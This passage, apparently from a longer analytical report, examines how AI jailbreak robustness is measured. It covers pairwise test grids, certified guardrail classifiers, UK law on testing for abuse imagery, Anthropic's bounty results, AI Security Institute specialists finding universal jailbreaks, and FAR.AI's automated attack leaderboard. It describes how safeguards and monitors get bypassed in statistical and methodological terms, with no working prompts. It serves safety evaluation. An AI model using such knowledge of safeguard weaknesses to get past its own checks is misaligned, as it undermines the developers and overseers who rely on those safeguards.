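The case for this approach rests largely on research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers there examined failure reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database to find how many factors had to take particular values together to trigger each failure. Most failures needed only one or two factors, and none needed more than six.

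In the example grid, pairwise testing reduces 36,000 combinations to 1,200. Each combination contains only one of the 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs of technique and language, so testers need at least 1,200 combinations. They can choose the harm and the medium in each one so that all the other pairs occur too. At 299 attempts per combination, the total falls from 10.8 million attempts to about 359,000. Testing three conversation lengths as well would triple the full grid, but 1,200 combinations could still cover every pair.

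The pairwise plan can replace the full grid only if each failure depends on no more than two factors. Suppose a safeguard fails only for one particular harm, requested with one technique in one language. The pairwise plan tests that technique and language together with only one of the ten harms, so it has about a 10 percent chance of including the failing combination. Covering every set of three factors would take 12,000 combinations, which is still a third of the full grid.

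NIST's findings may not carry over to jailbreaks. The failures it studied mostly arose in normal use or testing, whereas an attacker may keep adding factors until something works. Developers also tend to find and patch simple failures first, so those that remain probably depend on more factors. Developers could check this by changing one factor at a time in known bypasses to see which factors each bypass depends on.

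### When real attacks differ from the tests

Many developers test with public collections of harmful prompts instead of a grid. Kaur compared two such collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. One comparison used the words that prompts share, giving rare words more weight. The other used a neural network that converts each sentence into numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

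| Method | Similarity among benchmark prompts | Similarity between benchmark prompts and real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| Meaning | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. Some difference was inevitable, because harmful requests share a theme that ordinary conversation lacks. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries on a separate measure of distance between whole collections. A good result on one is therefore weak evidence about the other, although Kaur describes the two as partly redundant.

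Kaur notes that the real queries come from ordinary use, not attackers. Benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks, as their designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack prompts, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

A test run without failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate for the mix of prompts in the test, but by itself it puts no bound on the failure rate for the mix in real use, even if the two mixes look similar. The two rates can be very different, as in the earlier example, where the failure rate rose a thousandfold after someone posted a technique online, although the safeguard stayed the same.

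To apply the test bound to real attacks, the developer needs an assumption that links the distribution of real attacks, P, to the test distribution, Q. For example, the developer could assume that no prompt is more than c times as common in real attacks as in the test. The failure rate under P is then at most c times the rate under Q. If the test bound is 0.1 percent and c is 10, the bound for real attacks is 1 percent. If c is 1,000, the bound is 100 percent, which rules out no failure rate. Attackers who share a working prompt can raise c far above 1,000.

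Testing each cell separately requires a weaker assumption. If the failure rate is below 1 percent in every cell, the overall rate is also below 1 percent, however attackers divide their attempts among the cells. The developer must still assume that the prompts tested in each cell are as effective as those an attacker would write for that cell.

### Certifying a region instead of sampling it

A mathematical proof can sometimes cover infinitely many inputs at once. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this with input and output classifiers, which they call guardrail classifiers. Such a classifier converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. In the last step, it multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

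The researchers applied their proof only to this last step. They ran 10,000 toxic statements through a classifier, treated each representation as a point in space and drew a box around the points. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ along dimension i, the lowest total anywhere inside it is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight for that dimension and b is a constant. A higher total always gives a higher score, so if even this worst point scores above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box.

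Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. None of them passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. A failed box could be a false alarm, because it may enclose space that no text can reach. But some of the original toxic statements had scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below any threshold in the study. The single box had to contain those points, so it could not pass. Running the 10,000 statements through the classifiers would have revealed the same misses.

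The researchers then modeled the points as one or more bell-shaped clouds and calculated how much of each model's clouds lay above each of two thresholds. The ordinary threshold balanced missed toxic statements against false alarms, and the cautious one was low enough to catch all 100 toxic statements in a separate test. The last column below follows from the accuracy figures they report.

| Classifier | Toxic test statements caught, ordinary threshold | Share of clouds certified, ordinary threshold | Share of clouds certified, cautious threshold | Harmless test statements blocked, cautious threshold |
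|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 55% | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 90% | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 80% | 80% | 3 of 100 |

The two thresholds were the same for Llama. To reach its perfect figure, BERT had to block more than half of the harmless statements. The certified shares also depend on how well the clouds fit the points. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simplified cloud that ignores correlations between dimensions, so the 80 percent figure could be too high or too low.

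Even if a box passed, the proof would show only that the classifier blocks every text whose representation falls inside it, and harmful texts may fall outside. When Kezins and colleagues built Llama's single box from 9,900 toxic statements and tested it on 100 new ones, only 23 fell inside. Jailbreaks often disguise a request, which could easily move its representation outside the box. The proof also does not cover the many layers of the network that turn text into a representation, and the researchers describe a full analysis as an open problem.

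They also cannot convert a failing point back into text, so a developer learns that a gap may exist but not which prompt would exploit it. The study covered only toxicity, and a certificate for weapons or other harms would need its own examples.

### Cells that testers may not lawfully fill

Some cells in the grid stay empty because testing them could be a crime. To test whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, a tester has to request one, and if the safeguard fails, the tester has created an illegal image. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that UK developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such material even for safety testing. With no attempts in a cell, the upper bound on its failure rate is 100 percent, so a test report should mark the cell as untested, not as free of failures.

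Developers can still gather indirect evidence by running an input filter with no image generator attached and checking that it flags the requests. This tests only one layer and doesn't show what the generator or the output filter would do if a request got past the input filter.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a scheme for authorised testing. Under the proposal, ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, extended the proposal to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). Some campaigners said that more was needed (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher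 testing*). The scheme permits testing but does not by itself require developers to do any.

The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes the testing defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators of this kind for purposes such as testing, so passing the Act did not in itself authorise anyone to test. The AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says authorised organisations will have to work under strict conditions.

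The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create such images, punishable by up to five years in prison. In late August 2026 the official online text still marked this offence as not yet in force. Once in force, it could also restrict positive controls, because it may cover a model deliberately altered to produce these images. There is a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the person charged would have to prove it. Testers would therefore need permission for the control as well as for the attacks on the real system.

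## What human red-team campaigns have found

Human testers can pursue a promising attack for days, so their campaigns are better evidence of how much effort a bypass takes than a grid of prompts is. In Anthropic's published campaigns, volunteers working for bounties rarely found a universal jailbreak. By late 2025, specialists at the UK AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested. To estimate how long a real attacker would need, a developer has to decide which of these groups the attacker resembles.

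### Anthropic's first bounty and its public demonstration

Anthropic's two-month bounty tested a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, most of whom had jailbroken language models before. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

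Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this campaign is the low end of an estimate. Anthropic divided its usage logs into short intervals and counted every interval in which a participant sent a query. It chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have overstated their hours, in which case all these figures are too high.

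Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave, but nine answered more than six questions at that standard. When Anthropic required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. More than 30 reports met the half-detail standard on the easiest question and only four met it on the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result.

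One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged the answer, and did not count it as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it is reasonable in a test of the classifiers. But an attacker would not care which component had failed, so the count for the whole system should arguably have been one.

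Anthropic also ran a random tenth of the testers' queries against other versions of the system. A model with no safeguards gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16 percent of them, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Refusal training lowered this to 14 percent, and the two classifiers together lowered it to 0.5 percent. Because about five in six queries would have failed even without safeguards, the number of queries in a campaign like this overstates how severely it tested the safeguards.

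The public demonstration followed in February 2025.

| | First bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which submitted answers had passed, then one retry | Automatic grading during the attack |
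| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

According to Anthropic, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but only one used what the company considered a universal jailbreak. A second participant's jailbreak was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the prompt for some other questions. The other two participants' methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

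The system had changed too. The prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic had since developed a version that refused far less. Some of the prototype's resistance to attack may have come from refusing so much.

### Why the two results are compatible

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to attempts, so a campaign of 3,000 hours with no discovery is consistent with any rate up to one per 1,000 hours. The demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well below that limit. If the first bounty had the same true rate, the probability of finding nothing in 3,000 hours of testing would be e^(−3000/3700), or about 44 percent. For 4,720 hours, the mean estimate of testing time, the probability would be 28 percent.

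The two campaigns therefore give no good reason to think that one system was harder to break than the other. They also don't show that the two were equally hard, because a rate can't be estimated precisely from a single discovery.

The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. All four participants who answered every question in the demonstration did so on the sixth or seventh day. If testers had worked equally hard all week and success had been equally likely each day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1 percent. Participants probably needed time to learn how the system behaved, and some may have started only after Anthropic announced the prizes. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration after five days, it would have reported no universal jailbreak there either.

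*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a campaign in which a small group of the 324 testers produced the great majority of the attacks, and some testers were much more effective than others. A campaign's total hours don't show these differences between testers. On the mean estimate, participants in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each, and those in the demonstration averaged 11. If a universal jailbreak takes a good tester 30 hours, a campaign in which nearly everyone stops after ten may find none, however many people take part.

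### Four later systems

In January 2026 Anthropic reported bounty results for four more versions of its classifiers. The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query, meaning attacks that got a model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail given by a model without safeguards. Anthropic counted queries only from users who had more than 5 percent of their queries refused, to exclude people using the bounty for other purposes.

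The 95 percent intervals in the table are Clopper-Pearson intervals, calculated as if queries were independent.

| System (model protected) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together (Claude Opus 4) | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
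| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier (Claude Opus 4) | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production version (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Anthropic describes the production version as the most robust of the four systems. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query is the lowest, but chance could explain the difference. The production version and the oldest system had 14 high-risk vulnerabilities between them, and the production version received 198,000 of their combined 893,000 queries. If the two were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22 percent chance of turning up in the production version's campaign, and the chance of finding one or none there would have been about 15 percent. Comparing the production version with the second and third systems in the same way gives 25 percent and 11 percent.

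Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in the newer systems' favour would occur by chance about 4.5 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better, but it is weaker than that figure suggests, because the systems were pooled after the results were known and the test ignores the possibility that the newer designs were worse. Queries from the same tester are also not independent, so the true intervals are probably wider than those in the table.

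Anthropic also changed the campaign between the second system and the third. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their scoring guides. The last two changes should have made discoveries more likely. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which could have discouraged testers from reporting a jailbreak that worked on six of the eight. It also stopped charging queries against testers' credits. If testers send more queries per idea when queries are free, discoveries per query fall even if the safeguard is no stronger.

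Longer campaigns can have lower rates too, because testers make the easy discoveries first. Campaign length cannot explain the pattern here, since the oldest system received the most queries and still had the highest rate.

Universal jailbreaks were rarer. Four attacks on the oldest system answered all eight questions at half detail, as did one attack on the second system. For the third system, Anthropic says only that no single jailbreak answered every question in as much detail as a model without safeguards, which is a stricter standard for a universal jailbreak than half detail. Nobody found a universal jailbreak at half detail for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours, a higher upper limit than the one from the first bounty.

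### Hours per discovery and hours per tester

Anthropic also reports how long testers said their attacks had taken to develop. The four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system took an average of 27 hours, and the one for the second system took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the third system took 33 hours on average, and the only one in the production version took 30.

These figures come only from people who succeeded, so they leave out everyone who tried and gave up. In the production version's campaign, testers worked 1,736 hours in total and made one discovery, which took its finder 30 hours. Someone with the finder's skill and ideas might need 30 hours, but a developer predicting how often a similar group will find something should use the 1,736 hours, since nobody knows in advance which tester will succeed.

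An attacker of average skill working alone may never find a jailbreak, but a large group of attackers is likely to find one quickly. If attackers found jailbreaks at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours and together spent 10,000 hours a month looking, they would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one in the first month.

### What specialists found

Bounty results can fail to predict what more skilled people will do. The third system's bounty drew 569,000 queries without a fully detailed universal jailbreak, which by the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one such jailbreak per 190,000 queries. Anthropic says in a footnote, however, that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound may have been accurate for people like the bounty's participants, but it did not apply to these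 experts.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of leading AI systems since November 2023. A government statement about the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

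In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies (2025) says that the time needed to get past some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. Getting past safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Times also ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours across different providers' latest models. Davies attributes improvements to the work companies put into safeguards. Scores on general capability tests explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a more capable model is not necessarily harder to break.

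The time to first success is a noisy measure if testers attack each model only once. If testers discover successful attacks at a constant rate, search times follow an exponential distribution, and for two equally strong safeguards, the chance that the second search takes at least k times as long as the first is 1/(1 + k). For a 40-fold increase this is 2.4 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation, provided the Institute did not pick its most extreme pair of models. For the tenfold gap between providers it is 9 percent, and higher after accounting for the gap being between the best and worst of several.

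Even when specialists break every system, the time they need can still distinguish a weak safeguard from a strong one. The Institute was among the testers who found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, but the published hours are a total for several organisations, so readers cannot tell how long the Institute's own team searched.

The Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing on the successor model, in which the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI tried to fix them. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted on its own, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable.

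Unlike an ordinary attacker, these testers could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitored the conversation, knew the exact wording of its policy, and saw the classifiers' decisions in real time. OpenAI gave similar access to four private testing organisations, whose work lasted more than a month, and says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It also worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that the Institute had reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. That expectation seems well founded, because new jailbreaks had followed each round of fixes.

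### From hours to an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate expected harm from the time testers take to jailbreak a system. A regulator can't judge whether a system is safe to release just from knowing that a jailbreak takes 30 hours. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns a hypothetical developer and novice attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

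The safety case follows the five steps of the AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and combines all of this into an argument. Clymer and colleagues add a calculation that connects the evidence to the argument.

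Testers receive a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer then combines and extends these curves to estimate E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards. Because testers differ, E(r) is a distribution of times.

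The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep working, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The model assumes that the attacker has the same chance of success after either period. Subtracting the harm expected if nobody had the AI system gives the harm that the system adds.

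Suppose that making the poison from the earlier example requires 100 answers and that an attacker can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. Suppose ten novices try each year, 30 percent of them would keep going for 20 days, and anyone who finishes has a 10 percent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.3 a year. If the safeguards add 40 days and only 5 percent of novices would keep going for 60, the expected number falls to 0.05. If someone then posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, E(r) drops almost to zero and the expected number returns to 0.3.

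The result depends heavily on which hours go into E(r). Counting only the successful tester's 30 hours against the production version of Anthropic's classifiers would add about four working days to the 20, a delay that would put off few attackers. Counting all 1,736 hours of that campaign would add about 217 working days, which would put off nearly all of them. Using a separate curve for each tester avoids this choice, but most of the curves in a successful campaign would stop after a few requests, so the estimate would depend largely on how the developer extended them.

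After its first bounty, Anthropic made a simpler calculation, which it calls illustrative, for a process with several steps. It gave attackers a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten. An attacker would then get detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process about 0.6 percent of the time (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). However, the steps are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker who fails at one may find the answer elsewhere.

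Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but can be made cautious, and describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They assume, for example, that attempts are independent and occur at a steady rate. They also simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared after release. With their example parameters, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit, so a developer that could respond within one month would be in time. To notice the problem, the developer keeps red-teamers working after release and lets them search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks.

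This argument works only for harms that take a long time to prepare. If an attacker could cause great damage with a handful of answers, or within a few days, a month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

### Whether testers' hours match attackers' hours

The safety case requires testers who are, on average, more competent than novice attackers, with comparable resources and good reasons to try hard. Anthropic's bounty participants probably met the first condition, since most had jailbreaking experience. But a high average is not enough when one person can find a jailbreak and share it with everyone else. The relevant comparison is then between the best attackers and the best testers, and Anthropic's footnote shows that the bounty did not attract or sufficiently motivate everyone who could break the system.

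Some threats do not come from novices. OpenAI's analysis of cybersecurity risks, for example, includes criminal groups and mid-tier nation states. The Institute's specialists resemble these attackers more closely than bounty participants do, although a state could assign more people to the task for longer.

Pay affects how hard testers try and whom they tell about their findings. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty, or about $20 an hour based on the mean estimate of 4,720 hours. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports the same hourly rate for some of its testers, who needed no special skill at jailbreaking. The demonstration paid $55,000, or about $15 an hour, all to the four people who completed every question. A skilled person who could earn far more elsewhere had little financial reason to spend weeks on the bounty or the demonstration.

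A tester who finds a jailbreak could also sell it. The novice in the safety case has almost $30,000, about twice the top prize in Anthropic's first bounty. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks from black markets whenever a novice could afford them. Anthropic later offered up to $35,000, which is more than such a novice could pay, but a wealthier buyer could still offer more. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that testers own no shares in the developer, since shareholders may hold back if a successful attack could delay a release and lower the value of their shares.

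Feedback mostly makes testers faster than real attackers. The demonstration's automatic grader made some mistakes, but it was much quicker than following the instructions to see whether they work, as a real attacker would have to do. A novice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a more realistic test would not tell testers what information they are looking for and would penalise each wrong submission. A developer that wants a cautious estimate should instead give testers more feedback than attackers get.

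Account bans also slow real attackers. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration so that people could keep working on the same system. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix the weaknesses that attackers found. Banning testers would disrupt a campaign, so Clymer and colleagues propose telling testers when they would have been banned and adding the time needed to get a new account to their score. A separate team would measure that time, and experts would estimate it for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

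The production version's campaign shows how large this adjustment could be. Testers sent about 114 queries an hour, so a 30-hour search at that pace would involve about 3,400 queries. At a 5 percent block rate, the tester would trigger about 170 blocks. If a real attacker lost an account after every 20 blocks and needed five hours to replace it, eight bans would add 40 hours, bringing the total to 70. A careful attacker might send fewer suspicious queries and lose fewer accounts. Someone who already had a working jailbreak might get all the answers before the first ban.

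## What automated attack suites have found

An automated attack suite can send the same attacks to several companies' systems and grade all the answers by the same rule. Human campaigns seldom allow such comparisons, because the testers, pay and access differ from one campaign to the next. But a fixed suite, unlike a person, does not change its attacks when a safeguard blocks them, so blocking every attack in the suite is only limited evidence that a safeguard would stop a determined attacker.

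### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI published its *AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI's researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work.

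FAR.AI tested these 1,500 combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testing had three stages. A combination had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then at least half of 24, and finally at least 75 percent of all 72. FAR.AI counted any combination that passed the last stage as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

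| Model | Week of testing (2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The suite also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The hundreds of successes on Grok and Gemini are a positive control showing that the attacks can work and that the grader can recognise when they do. They do not show that the suite could find a weakness in a much stronger safeguard.

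### What one jailbreak in the count means

A combination counts if it is universal in any one of the five domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew harmful information "across every domain we tested". FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the technical results contradict the announcement if it means a universal jailbreak for every domain.

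The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds the random and expert results together to get 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are different combinations, but many may be variations on the same idea, so FAR.AI's more detailed cost estimates discount near-duplicates.

The press release also says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". This is true for universal jailbreaks but not quite for individual requests. When FAR.AI sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, the grader recorded a harmful answer from GPT-5.6 Sol to one of the 36 more technical cyber requests, though the grader may have been wrong.

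The grader consisted of three automated checks, all run by the model GPT-5.4-mini. To test the grader, FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand. It wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. These misses make the 75 percent threshold harder to reach. If the grader missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent on average and usually fall below the threshold. In biology the grader missed a third of the successful attacks, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would average only 67 percent.

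These figures are rough because the labelled answers were not a random sample of what a strong jailbreak produces. Ten expert-guided jailbreaks did reach the threshold in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3. FAR.AI argues that the grader's misses do not affect the comparison between models, and the miss rates for Grok and Gemini were indeed similar. But the labelled answers from Claude and GPT models contained no successful jailbreaks, so FAR.AI could not measure how often the grader would miss one from those models.

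### How zero successes became $14,200

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI divided what it had spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This cannot work for a model with no successes, because it would mean dividing by zero. For those models FAR.AI used a different calculation, which is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per success

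The calculation assumes an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on 103, enough to be fairly sure that a jailbreak is universal. When no combination has succeeded, FAR.AI calculates the last term by replacing the zero with three, as in the rule of three. For 1,000 random combinations, this gives a success rate of at most one in 333.

*AI Security Leaderboard* describes the result as 95 percent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That overstates the result, because the calculation sets a minimum for the average cost of a search, not for the cost of every search. If exactly three combinations in 1,000 were universal jailbreaks, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average to find one, but would have a 63 percent chance of finding one within 333 attempts. Most attackers would therefore spend less than the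 average.

FAR.AI's $14,200 figure is also hard to reconcile with the formula. When almost every combination fails the screen, screening should cut the attempts per combination from 103 to about eight, and the minimum cost by a factor of about 13. Yet FAR.AI gives the same figure with and without screening. It also gives that figure for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the price per attempt is supposed to depend on the model. The figure appears to be a single shared limit, so it is little help in estimating the cost of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in particular.

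FAR.AI claims a gap of more than a hundredfold by comparing this limit with averages from the simpler method. The detailed method gives costs of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where the suite succeeded, so by that method the gap is at least 69 to 139 times, depending on the domain. For Grok in cyber, the simpler method gives $24 and the detailed method $206. The models rank the same under both methods, and FAR.AI found that the ranking also held when it varied the assumptions. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

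### What the random attacks can bound

In the first stage alone, each model faced 60,000 prompts (1,500 combinations on 40 requests each). But for a claim about universal jailbreaks, each combination counts as only one trial. With no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations, the 95 percent upper bound on their share is about 0.3 percent. If every combination were equally likely to be drawn, about 300,000 of the 100 million could still be universal jailbreaks.

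This bound applies only to combinations of the 67 techniques, sampled as FAR.AI sampled them and judged by its grader. A technique outside the collection could succeed every time and the bound would still hold.

The red-teamer chose the 500 expert-guided combinations for their chance of success, so they do not support a bound of this kind. But an expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. If the expert had even the smaller advantage against Fable 5, finding no universal combination among the 500 would lower the bound for random combinations from 0.3 to about 0.05 percent. Nobody knows whether the advantage carries over to a stronger safeguard, however, and combinations that one person designed may all fail for the same reason.

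FAR.AI uses the same techniques to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if its safeguards prevent every known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably getting detailed help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. FAR.AI does not treat meeting this minimum as proof that a model is secure. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already block.

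A pass may become less informative over time, because developers can train their safeguards on a published list of techniques without making those safeguards better at stopping other techniques. FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to revise the standard as methods change.

A system can also pass an attack test by refusing too much. Fable 5's filters blocked every harmful request that FAR.AI sent without a jailbreak. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave recalls asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated this as a biology question and sent it to an older model.

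### A fixed suite beside adaptive experts

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute had found them in every round of its pre-launch testing, often within hours. Several differences between the tests could explain why the results differ.

The Institute tested versions that OpenAI was still changing in response to the Institute's reports. OpenAI published its system card on 9 July 2026, and FAR.AI tested the released model the following week. Some of the weaknesses the Institute had exploited were probably gone by then.

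The Institute's universal jailbreaks were all in cybersecurity, so they conflict with only one of FAR.AI's five zeros. OpenAI's filters also seem weaker in cybersecurity. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the biological cases but only 80.6 percent of the cyber ones.

The tests also differed in what they asked of the model. In each test, FAR.AI sent one message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and graded the model's written reply. The Institute also tested long tasks in which the model used tools. It had inside access to the monitoring system, while FAR.AI had only the access that any paying developer has.

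The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't show how much the experts gained from adapting. FAR.AI could test this by running its suite on a pre-launch version that the Institute had broken. If the suite still found nothing, its failure to find anything in the released model would be weak evidence that OpenAI's fixes had worked. The GPT-5.5 results hint that adapting helped, since the Institute had found a universal jailbreak in six hours and the fixed suite found none, but OpenAI may have patched that jailbreak between the two tests.

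FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, mainly because running a search against a live system for every combination and request would be too expensive. Gleave does not treat the clean results as proof of strength against such attacks. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he thinks a determined expert could break the OpenAI and Anthropic models in weeks. The Institute took only hours, but it had inside information.

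Gleave has nonetheless become more optimistic about defence. He doubted for a decade that anyone could make AI systems robust, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker seeks detailed help with a harmful request over several turns. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating through thousands of words without any monitor noticing. He is less hopeful about requests that are also useful for legitimate work, which are common in cybersecurity.

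### Repetition and adaptation

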